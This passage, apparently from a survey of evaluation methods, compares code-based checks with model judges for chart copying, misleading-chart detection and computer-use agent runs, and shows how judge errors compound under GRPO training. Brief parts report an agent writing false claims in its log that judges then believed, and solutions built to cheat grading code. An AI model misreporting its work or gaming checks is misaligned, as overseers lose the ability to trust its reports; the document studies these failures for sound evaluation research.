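An invented example shows how these scores behave. The original is a bar chart of revenue in four regions, with each bar in a different colour. It has ten pieces of text: a title, the axis title "Revenue (millions)", four region names, and the numbers 0, 10, 20 and 30. The copy is identical except that its axis title is "Revenue (thousands)" and one bar is red instead of green. Suppose the colour formula gives this red and green a similarity of 0.4.

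| *ChartMimic* score | Items in each chart | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Layout | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour | 4 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The average is 0.94, or 94 out of 100. The wrong unit makes every value wrong by a factor of a thousand, but it lowers the score by only 2.5 points, less than the 3.75 points for the wrong colour. Leaving out the axis title would lower the score even less, because all nine remaining pieces of text would match, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95.

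If the copy also swapped the heights of two bars, its score would stay at 94, because none of the four lists contains the data. Chart2Code has a separate data score and *VisEval* compares the values, so either could catch the swap. But *VisEval*'s comparison would presumably pass the copy with the wrong unit, since its bars have the right heights.

A pixel metric weights each fault by its area. If the picture measures 800 by 600 pixels and the red bar 100 by 250, the wrong colour affects 25,000 of the 480,000 pixels, or about 5%. The wrong word for the unit might change 300 pixels, or 0.06%, so the metric would treat the colour as a much larger error. It would also penalise a harmless margin change that moved the whole chart three pixels to the right, because every letter and edge would be out of place.

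### Full marks for a bad chart, low marks for a good one

Code can give full marks to a chart that is hard to read. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to copy charts, using rules much like *ChartMimic*'s as its reward. When they used only these rules, the model produced a chart with overlapping text that still earned the full reward of 1, because the rules compare the content of the text but not its position. According to the paper, training on such rules alone can also leave inaccurate data points and badly sized fonts.

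This is a gap in one set of rules, not a limit of code in general. Matplotlib can report the rectangle each piece of text occupies, and a few more lines of code could test whether any two overlap. *VisEval* already computes every element's position to find text that runs off the canvas. But someone has to foresee each such fault and write a rule for it.

Code-based scores can also penalise a matching chart, because different programs can draw the same picture. In Matplotlib, a programmer can draw a scatter plot with the `scatter` function or with the `plot` function set to show markers without lines. The two charts can look the same, but *ChartMimic*'s type score would be zero because the function names differ.

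The layout score has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues' published sample code skips any panel that does not belong to a grid. If the original uses a grid and the copy places its panels by coordinates, the copy gets a layout score of zero. That would lower the code score of an otherwise perfect copy from 100 to 75. A judge that looks only at the picture would not make either mistake.

*ChartMimic*'s checks also work only for Matplotlib. They replace functions inside that library, so they would record nothing for the R and LaTeX charts in Chart2NCode, the three-language dataset described earlier. Chart2Code's checks cover some related Python libraries, such as Seaborn and NetworkX, but depend on how those libraries store a figure.

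### Comparing the two scores on the same charts

The six-part GPT-4o rubric described earlier also comes from *ChartMimic*. It gives 20 points each to chart type, text, data and style, and 10 each to layout and clarity. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the code score and GPT-4o's score.

These weights limit how far any one fault can lower the overall score. A judge that follows the rubric can take off at most 10 points for overlapping text, which lowers the overall score by 5. A copy with completely wrong data that is otherwise perfect can still get 80 from the judge and 100 from the code, for an overall score of 90. The rubric's data criterion is also mainly whether the trends look similar, so a judge could give full marks when a single value is wrong.

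Yang and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,200 copies from 0 to 100 for similarity to the original, to find out which score people agree with more. The code score had a correlation of 0.768 with the human ratings, compared with 0.704 for GPT-4o's score. CLIP's measure of image similarity reached only 0.53, and CLIP had trouble telling chart types apart. Squaring these correlations shows that the code score accounts for 59% of the variation in human ratings, GPT-4o's score for 50% and CLIP's for 28%.

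Yang and colleagues attribute the code's advantage to the details it can extract from a program. That is plausible, but the test put the judge, GPT-4o, at a disadvantage because it had drawn all 1,200 copies itself. If it missed a thin line when copying a chart, it may well have missed the same line when grading the copy. The result also dates from 2024 and applies only where a correct program exists to compare with.

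The choice of grader made little difference to how the models ranked. The code and GPT-4o put the 17 models in nearly the same order on the plain copying task, and no model moved by more than two places. Crashes explain part of this agreement, because programs that crash score zero with both graders, and the share of programs that ran varied from 41% to 93% across models.

In the newer Chart2Code paper, Tang and colleagues scored each chart in three ways: with their own scoring code, with GPT-5-mini given the chart's program, and with GPT-5-mini given the chart's image. The table shows results for 1,010 editing tasks, in which a model had to change an existing chart as instructed.

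| Model that edited the charts | Programs that ran | Code score | GPT-5-mini, program | GPT-5-mini, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.2% | 70.8 | 72.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.0% | 70.9 | 75.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 63.7 | 66.5 | 25.4 |
| Seed-1.6-VL | 70.0% | 61.8 | 65.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.6% | 59.3 | 49.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0% | 49.2 | 44.4 | 9.4 |

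The scores for pictures are less than half as high as the code scores, but the two are strongly correlated, at about 0.81 across all 29 sets of editing results in the paper. Tang and colleagues conclude that checks on the program "correlate poorly with actual visual similarity", but a difference in level does not show a poor correlation. The 0.81 figure compares averages for whole models, so the two scores could still disagree about many individual charts.

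The code scores are high partly because some properties are easy to get right. GPT-5.2 scored 95 for chart type and 84 for text, but 65 for data and 58 for both colour and legend. Its average of 71 doesn't mean that 71% of its charts were correct. The picture scores may be low because the judge's prompt was strict. In a separate test with 20 computer science students, Tang and colleagues found a strong correlation between the picture scores and human scores, but a correlation doesn't show whether the picture scores are too high or too low.

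GPT-5-mini gave programs scores close to the code's and far above those it gave pictures. The grader's input therefore seems to matter more here than whether the grader was a model or code. The prompts also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

### Finding misleading charts

A chart can reproduce its data correctly and still mislead, for example if its vertical axis starts at 36%. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a linter, a program that checks for violations of design rules. The paper's Misviz dataset has 2,604 real charts from the web, 69% of which contain at least one of 12 faults. A second dataset, Misviz-synth, has 57,665 charts generated in Matplotlib, about 61% of which have a fault.

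The linter has rules for six of the 12 faults. It needs a list of each axis's labels and their positions, which is available for the synthetic charts but not for pictures from the web. The researchers therefore trained DePlot, a small model that extracts tables from charts, to read the axes from the picture. Precision in the table is the share of flagged charts that really were misleading, and recall is the share of misleading charts that the grader flagged.

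| Grader | Precision, real charts | Recall, real charts | Precision, synthetic | Recall, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linter, true axes | – | – | 99.7% | 52.2% |
| Linter, axes read by DePlot | 63.1% | 20.4% | 98.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-o3 (2025) | 86.6% | 90.1% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 84.5% | 94.3% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 76.6% | 86.5% | 68.5% | 89.9% |

On synthetic charts, the linter was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed half of the misleading charts, mostly because it had no rule for their faults. The six faults it checks for account for about 69% of the misleading synthetic charts, and with the true axes it caught roughly three quarters of those.

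On real charts, the linter's precision was 63%, lower than the 69% expected from flagging charts at random. Its figures imply that it flagged about 27% of the honest charts and only 20% of the misleading ones. The rules had not changed, but DePlot had been trained to read axes on Matplotlib charts and often misread the more varied axes found on the web.

The models did much better on real charts but raised many false alarms. GPT-o3's figures imply that it flagged about 31% of the honest real charts and about a third of the honest synthetic ones. The linter flagged about 1% of the honest synthetic charts. Someone who generates charts in Matplotlib and wants few false alarms would do better with the linter, at least for the six faults it covers.

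The linter's near-perfect precision probably overstates how well it would do on other people's programs. Tonglet and colleagues added the synthetic faults with their own plotting functions, then adjusted the rules on charts from the same source.

The published precision and recall are for all faults combined. The closest figures for individual faults come from a small side test, in which the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-72B label about 4,000 other charts from the web and then checked ten charts per label by hand.

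| Fault | What the linter looks for | Qwen2.5-VL-72B's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven tick intervals | Spacing between labels that is not constant | 90% |
| Groups of unequal size | Bins of different widths | 40% |
| Two vertical axes | Two vertical axes with different labels | 30% |
| Axis cut off | A vertical axis that starts above zero | 20% |
| Axis upside down or reversed | Labels in reverse order | 20% |
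| Items in an odd order | Dates out of sequence | 20% |
| 3D effects | No rule | 100% |
| Continuous values split into categories | No rule | 70% |
| Pie chart that doesn't show parts of a whole | No rule | 60% |
| Sizes that don't match the labelled values | No rule | 40% |
| Axis range too wide or too narrow | No rule | 30% |
| Line chart of unconnected categories | No rule | 0% |

With ten charts per fault, only the largest differences in this table are reliable. A measured precision of 20% is compatible with a true precision from about 3% to 56%. Still, the judge was often wrong about faults that have simple definitions, such as an axis that starts above zero or runs backwards. Code can test for either one with a single comparison.

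A judge with high precision for uneven ticks can still miss many of them. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on synthetic charts and attributed 14 to misread axes. The model often overlooked uneven intervals on long axes with many labels. On real charts, 10 of 30 errors came from misjudging the size of bars or pie slices.

About half of the errors in both samples were errors of interpretation rather than perception. GPT-4.1 misapplied the definitions, for instance by reporting two vertical axes because a chart had several lines. It also flagged pie charts whose numbers did not add up to 100, although the numbers were counts, not percentages. A clearer prompt might fix some of these errors, but fixing misread axes requires a better model or access to the data.

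### Language models against a logic solver

Misviz requires models to both read the chart and apply the rules. Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?*, removed most of the difficulty of reading by giving models the chart as text. They generated 2,000 charts in Vega-Lite, which describes a chart as a structured list of settings. The correct answers came from Draco, which stores design guidelines as logical constraints, and from a solver that works out which constraints each chart triggers.

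Five open models received the chart's settings, up to 50 rows of its data, and the rules in plain English. They had to list the rules the chart triggered. The table gives F1 scores for the two best models on selected rules.

| The rule applies when | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| The chart uses a logarithmic scale | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Size carries data on marks other than points or text | 1.00 | 0.12 |
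| A bar or area chart uses a logarithmic scale | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Both axes show the same field | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Shapes stand for more than 8 values | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| A categorical scale has more than 10 values | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Points overlap | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| An ordered scale has more than 30 values | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The horizontal axis has more than 50 separate values | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-OSS 20B averaged 0.68 over all the rules, Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.23, and the three smaller models averaged between 0.07 and 0.14. GPT-OSS did very well on rules that depend on one or two settings, but badly on most rules that require counting many values or working out whether marks overlap.

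Some of the failures result from flaws in the test. A model given only 50 rows cannot confirm that an axis has more than 50 values. The rule about overlapping points applies when "overlap is detected", but it gives no method for detecting overlap. The rule about more than 30 values is a fairer test, because 50 rows can contain that many, and GPT-OSS still scored zero on it.

Some of the successes are less impressive because several "rules" only describe ordinary features of a chart, and a model can score highly on them by finding a keyword in the settings, without understanding why a design works. One rule applies whenever a chart uses a logarithmic scale, and another whenever it plots points against two continuous axes, as a normal scatter plot does. Draco treats many such features as mild preferences to weigh against each other, not as errors.

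The study also used the solver's output as the correct answers, so no model could outscore the solver. It therefore measures how well models reproduce Draco's verdicts, but not whether people would agree with them.

The same group tested stronger models in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* (2026) and gave some of them a picture of the chart. From text alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.678 and GPT-4o 0.529. Adding the picture raised these to 0.716 and 0.564, though Gemini's gain was no larger than the variation between its runs. Two open models did not improve with the picture.

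The solver worked out the correct answers from the settings, so a model could gain nothing by noticing a fault that appears only in the picture, such as a legend that hides the data. The result therefore doesn't show that pictures are of little use to a judge.

Gemini was better at repairing charts. When the researchers named one broken rule and asked for a corrected chart, the new chart satisfied that rule 94% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that models correct faults more reliably than they detect them. But the repair task told Gemini which fault to fix, so it did not have to detect the fault, which is harder for it.

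A serious limit of the solver is that it can check only charts translated into Draco's own language. The researchers also tried to translate 1,981 Vega-Lite charts that another team had gathered from GitHub, but succeeded with only 307, or 15%. The rest had incompatible syntax, missing data or unsupported features such as several linked panels. A language model can at least attempt to grade all 1,981.

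### Which faults each grader catches

Code is better than a model at grading exact properties that a program sets explicitly. Tang and colleagues asked five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple questions about charts. In one chart the labels under the axis were tilted by 45 degrees, and all five models answered that they were not tilted. In another, only one of the five gave the right position for the legend. The researchers chose these single examples to illustrate a weakness, but code can read both properties directly from the figure object.

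Judges are more useful for faults in how separate elements fit together on the page. In *ChartJudgeBench*, the strongest judge nearly always chose a clean chart over one with overlapping text, but it graded charts much more leniently when they were shown one at a time. The table compares the two graders when the code has access to the program or the data.

| Fault | Code | Judge looking at the picture |
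|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | Catches them if it compares the data, which *ChartMimic*'s code does not | Can miss a single wrong point or bar |
| Wrong or missing text | Catches it if a correct version exists | Misses some spelling errors |
| Wrong shade, line style or label angle | Catches it if a rule covers that property | Unreliable |
| Axis cut off, reversed or unevenly spaced | Catches it | Misses some and raises false alarms |
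| Too many categories | Catches it by counting | Untested with pictures; models reading text often fail |
| Overlapping text or a legend over the data | Misses it unless a rule compares positions | Strong judges often catch it |
| Correct chart drawn in an unexpected way | May wrongly fail it | Usually unaffected |

Both graders can miss the same fault. If one bar in a *ChartMimic* copy is slightly too short, the code does not compare its height, and the judge's rubric mainly covers trends. A benchmark that averages the two scores would then give a wrong chart nearly full marks. Adding a data check, as *Chart2Code* does, catches such faults wherever the correct values are available.

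Bars or slices that don't match their labelled values are harder to detect. This is the most common fault in Misviz, affecting about a third of the real charts. The linter has no rule for it because it reads only the axes, and GPT-4.1 often misjudged sizes. For a generated chart, code could compare each bar's height with the number printed on it, but for a picture from the web it would first have to measure the bar, the step the models got wrong.

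Other charts mislead without breaking any design rule, for example by using a slanted title or leaving out inconvenient years. Tonglet and colleagues excluded these from Misviz because detecting them would require very different methods. If the data table was incomplete, code that compares the chart with the table would find nothing wrong, and neither would a model that saw only the picture.

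## Web and software tasks graded by both a model and code

A chart image usually contains everything the user asked for, but when an AI agent (a model that operates a browser or other software for a user) finishes a task, the screen shows only part of the result. The rest is in files, databases and settings. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes three runs that look correct in every frame but fail. In one, the agent types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. In another, it edits an image without exporting it. In the third, it adds a bookmark that the browser does not keep.

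### Reading the state behind the screen

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a checking program for each of 33 desktop applications. Each program reads the application's state through the most reliable channel available, such as a browser's debugging interface, an application's own database or a saved file. One task is to add commission rates and amounts for 20 sales records to a spreadsheet. The code opens the workbook and checks, among other things, that cell D2 contains an IF formula that produces the right rate. A task succeeds only if every check passes. The software also tries to save open documents before checking, so an agent that doesn't save its work may still pass.

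Human annotators graded 120 finished runs. The grading code agreed with them on 113 (94%), and a model judge agreed with them on 95 (79%). The judge read the agent's log, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It missed small differences, such as when an agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell instead of filling two adjacent cells.

The gap was much smaller on single checks, where agreement was 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge. A task has about seven checks, and one mistake can change the verdict. If mistakes were independent, the code would get all seven right 83% of the time and the judge 57%. The judge's agreement on whole tasks was higher than 57%, partly because a task that fails one check still fails however the judge marks the others.

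The comparison favours code because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. It is hard to check with code, for example, whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

A model also helped make the code this accurate. On 450 practice tasks, the code and a model evaluator disagreed 159 times, and the code was at fault in 76 of those cases. One program looked for photo tags in the wrong database, got an error, and marked four satisfied requirements as failures. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76 faults and raised the code's agreement with people from 85% to 94%. Before the repairs, the code's agreement with people was only six points higher than the judge's.

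### Rules that miss successes, judges that miss failures

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. They compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' own rules, which typically check for a particular answer, web address or page element. Some judges saw a screenshot of the final page, and others saw its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

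| Grader | Precision | Valid acceptance (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, page outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |

The rules rejected 44% of the true successes, often because of how the answer was worded. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule failed it for not giving the name alone.

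No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. If, for example, 30% of all runs had truly succeeded, the figures in the table would imply that the GPT-4o judge accepted about 15% of the failed runs and the rules accepted about 5%.

The size of the error also varied between agents. The next table gives the success rates on WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites.

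| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o's success rate was nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's in the experts' grading, but Qwen's was higher under both the model judge and the rule-based checks. The judge's success rate for Qwen was 19 points too high, compared with 5 to 9 points for the other agents. The rule-based success rates were too low for both Qwen and GPT-4o, but much more so for GPT-4o. Averaging the judge's and the rule-based success rates would still have put Qwen ahead.

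Many of the judges' errors came from relying on the agent's account of what it had done. One agent opened the wrong product but wrote in its log that it had opened the item in the second row and second column, and the judge repeated the claim. In another run, the agent put a box of cereal in the cart without buying it, but the judge's explanation described a purchase. GPT-4o mini did almost as well without seeing the final page, with a precision of 60.7% and a valid acceptance of 73.9%. Most of the judge's score came from the text, as in the tests that removed the image from a question.

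### Which rules are too strict

A rule's strictness depends largely on what it compares. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models labelled every run, and people reviewed all the disagreements and a sample of the rest. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded and the check was wrong, and in another seven the task was broken.

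The checks had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs on WebArena (22%). This fits the earlier study, whose figures imply that about 24% of the rules' failure verdicts on WebArena were wrong. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the checks had wrongly failed 8 of 57 runs (14%). *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an OSWorld example in which an agent added a spreadsheet column at position D but the script checked only column C.

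Dong and colleagues reviewed 24 failed runs from WorkArena, where the code checks named fields in business records, and found none that had been wrongly failed. With only 24 runs, the true rate of wrongful failures could be as high as 14%. The result suggests that code is less likely to reject valid work when the task determines exactly which record should change. Because the review covered only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often any of these benchmarks pass bad work.

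### A verifier that can look for itself

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, compared three automatic graders, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. The first was a judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot and replied with one word. For the second, the model wrote a script to check each task, with full access to the device, and ran it once. The third, VeriCUA, first explored the application to find where it kept its data, then listed the task's requirements and tested them by inspecting the screen or reading files and databases. It could abstain if the evidence was inconclusive.

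The correct verdicts came from the official checks of three benchmarks, AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (tasks in scientific software). VeriCUA's abstentions count as rejections in the first three columns of figures.

| Benchmark | Grader | Accuracy | Valid acceptance | False acceptance | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
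| AndroidWorld | Generated checks | 82.4% | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated checks | 75.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated checks | 76.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
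| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

The AndroidWorld false acceptance rates don't quite match the study's other figures, which imply rates of 15%, 20% and 7%. Accuracy can also make a grader look better than it is when most runs fail. Only 24% of the ScienceBoard runs succeeded, so rejecting every run would have been 76% accurate, more than the screenshot judge and almost as much as the generated checks.

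When VeriCUA reached a verdict, it was right 95% of the time on AndroidWorld, 89% on OSWorld and 92% on ScienceBoard. It failed to pass 46 of the 160 successful OSWorld runs. Judging from these figures, it abstained on about 42 of those and wrongly rejected about four. Someone collecting good runs as training data could discard the undecided ones, but measuring an agent's success rate would require another way to grade them.

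Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from being able to abstain, which the other two graders could not. A test on AndroidWorld isolates the benefit of access to the application's data. When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen, it decided 45% of the cases and accepted 58% of the successful runs. When it could also use code, it decided 82% and accepted 88%, with the same three false acceptances. In one case, an agent had recorded three video clips when the task required one. The other two graders passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media database.

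The advantage nearly disappeared when VeriCUA could examine only a recording. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a judge that looked at the last few frames in a single call to the same model. It kept a clear lead on the 284 hardest runs (70.4% against 57.0%). When the single-call judge used Claude Opus 4.8, it reached 89.7% on all the runs and 69.7% on the hard ones. A stronger model can therefore make up for a simpler method when neither grader can open the application.

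Selecting the evidence for a judge can also greatly increase its agreement with people. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge of agents' runs agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when it received raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% of the time when a separate step first extracted the relevant evidence.

### When the reference is too strict

An overly strict official check makes a judge look more lenient than it is. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official check had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs counted as VeriCUA's false acceptances. If those 18 runs count as successes, VeriCUA's false acceptance rate falls from 14% (28 of 201) to about 5% (10 of 183). If the screenshot judge accepted the same 18 runs, its rate would fall from 28% to 21%.

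The second correction is only an illustration, because Sun and colleagues report the estimate for VeriCUA alone. But any study that uses strict code checks as its answer key will count some of a judge's correct acceptances as errors. The expert labels in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* avoid this problem, and judges still accepted many failed runs there, so bad answer keys do not fully explain their leniency.

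### Judging the data instead of the screen

The tasks in *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) involve no screen images. They use copies of four web services: the project tracker Linear, the messaging service Slack, the file store Box and a calendar. Both graders read the service's data from before and after the agent's work. One is a program that a DeepSeek model wrote in advance, and the other is a DeepSeek model that investigates each result afresh in up to twelve steps. The comparison therefore tests a model's judgement against code and provides no evidence about vision.

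The results differ greatly between two parts of the study. One part used faults in collections, such as leaving out a file that the request covers. The other, the reuse study, kept the instruction but changed the starting data to see whether a program written for one situation still worked in another.

| Test | Grader | Valid results accepted | Failed results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection faults | Program, DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 3.5% |
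| Collection faults | Judge, DeepSeek Flash | 98.6% | 31.7% |
| Changed starting data | Program, DeepSeek Flash | 89.6% | 2.1% |
| Changed starting data | Judge, DeepSeek Flash | 100% | 5.2% |
| Changed starting data | Program, DeepSeek Pro | 88.5% | 3.7% |
| Changed starting data | Judge, DeepSeek Pro | 97.4% | 2.1% |

The kind of fault probably explains most of the difference. To notice one missing file, a grader has to check the whole collection. A program's loop does this every time, but a model can stop after several items and pass the rest unchecked. The failures in the reuse study were more varied and included wrong people and wrong values, which a judge can often check against a single record.

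Changing the starting data can also make a checking program grade incorrectly. In one task, a garden plot must be assigned to someone while keeping its initial status. That status was "Active" when DeepSeek Pro wrote the program and "Dormant" in the later test. One version of the program hard-coded "Active", so it rejected the correct result and accepted a wrong one. A model judge avoids this error because it works out the requirement from the current data each time.

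The 31.7% does not represent the judge's general rate of false acceptance. On 556 ordinary results of agents' work, the Flash judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which it accepted valid results and rejected failed ones) of 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the programs. Both did worse on the collection faults, where the programs scored 87% and the judge 83%. Both DeepSeek models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so a stronger setting might catch more of the missing items.

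The study used GPT-6 Astra to audit its answer key, a set of rules written in code. The model judged 195 results from data tables without seeing the labels, and could run Python to look up records and do arithmetic. It reached a verdict on 192 and agreed with the label on 191 of them. The sample was probably harder than average because it included many results on which the graders had disagreed.

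The audit mainly supports the labels, but also suggests that a strong model with the right data can judge such tasks almost perfectly. Its results are not directly comparable with the DeepSeek results, which came from different models and a different mix of cases. Ning and colleagues also used a related OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to develop the answer key, so the two models may share some misreadings.

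### Programs that reject everything

Grading code written by a model often rejects valid work because of a wrong assumption about the data. Ning and colleagues examined 149 false rejections from 22 programs and traced 109 to how a program handled identifiers or represented values. Only eight came from overlooking a permitted alternative. After targeted edits, the programs accepted all 149 results and still rejected the 18 failed results available for testing.

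In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of code on a larger scale. They had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions, including valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to cheat the check. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of the invalid ones.

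One task asked an agent to handle a customer's credit card. Astra's program listed permitted operations but left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. Valid solutions could include that query, and the program rejected all nine of them. Astra had tried to test the program, but its example of a good solution did not include the query, and the test never finished.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate set of tests with Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution, depending on the settings. The other programs must have accepted nearly all the valid solutions. A low average can therefore result from some programs rejecting everything, and running each program on one solution known to be good would identify them. That test would not show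 whether a program accepts other valid solutions.

Programs did worst on tasks that depend on an application's state or on a record of the agent's actions. Averaged over the 19 models, they accepted 28% of valid solutions to these tasks, compared with 79% for tasks that required only the right function calls.

### Where the pattern breaks down

In most of these comparisons, code is too strict and judges are too lenient, but both have clear exceptions. Yin and colleagues removed 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark, because its grading code counted skipped tests as passes. On WebArena, the rules that missed so many successes also had a precision of 79%, so about a fifth of the runs they passed were failures. The generated checks in the VeriCUA study accepted about as many failed runs as the screenshot judge did.

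Judges can also be too strict. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 runs of phone tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the model, 48 runs were misjudged by at least four of the five judge designs, and 30 of those were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such runs, and 71 were failures that the judges had accepted.

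The two models made different mistakes on the same kind of evidence. GPT-5-mini often relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier, or missed a change that was not visible on the screen. Qwen accepted partly finished work and overlooked conditions in the request, such as the user wanting the nearest car park. An invisible change can therefore lead one judge to reject good work, while another assumes the task succeeded.

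A GPT-5.6 Terra judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) was stricter still. People passed 20 of 80 tasks, and the judge passed 15 of those and none of the others. An attempt had to satisfy every rubric item, which makes any grader stricter. If a judge correctly approves each of seven items 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 81% of perfect attempts. With only 15 acceptances, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 20%. *CUA-Universe* (2026) provides firmer evidence that a judge can avoid false acceptances. Of the 480 runs its judge accepted, people rated 475 as complete successes and five as partial ones.

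A judge's strictness can also vary with the agent it is grading. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested three judges that read only the code changes submitted by programming agents, and checked their verdicts against the software's own tests. The judges accepted more of the failed changes when these came from more capable agents, even on the same tasks, presumably because those changes looked more like correct solutions.

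This weakens the correction described earlier, in which a developer uses the judge's known error rates to recover the true success rate. Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed 50% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of valid work from both, but it accepts 50% of invalid work from the old version and 60% from the new one. The reported success rates are then 65% and 70%, a false gain of five points. Correcting the new version's rate with the old version's error rates gives (70 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 67%, which increases the false gain to 17 points. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5.

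## Using the judge's score to train a model

In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores shape future outputs, because each update makes charts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A rare fault that the judge wrongly rewards can therefore become common. Suppose one chart in 1,000 has such a fault. On a benchmark, the judge's mistake would hardly change the average score. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of the fault by 1.5, about half of all charts will have it after 17 rounds.

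### From four scores to an update

Recent systems that learn to draw charts and web pages typically use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same request, and the software compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the invented example below, chart A is attractive but has one bar at the wrong height.

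| Chart | Score if the judge misses the error | Advantage | Score if the judge catches it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attractive, one wrong bar | 0.8 | +1.00 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| B: plain, correct | 0.6 | +0.33 | 0.6 | +0.82 |
| C: plain, correct | 0.6 | +0.33 | 0.6 | +0.82 |
| D: program crashes | 0.0 | −1.67 | 0.0 | −1.63 |

If the judge misses the error, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so training reinforces the wrong chart three times as strongly as each correct one.

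Adding the same amount to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally generous to all charts does no harm. But a very lenient judge may give all four charts the same score, in which case every advantage is zero and the charts provide no training signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. If three charts score 0.70 and the fourth scores 0.71, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, larger than chart A's. A gap that small could easily be noise. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of updates, but the effect of a consistent preference, such as one for bright colours, accumulates.

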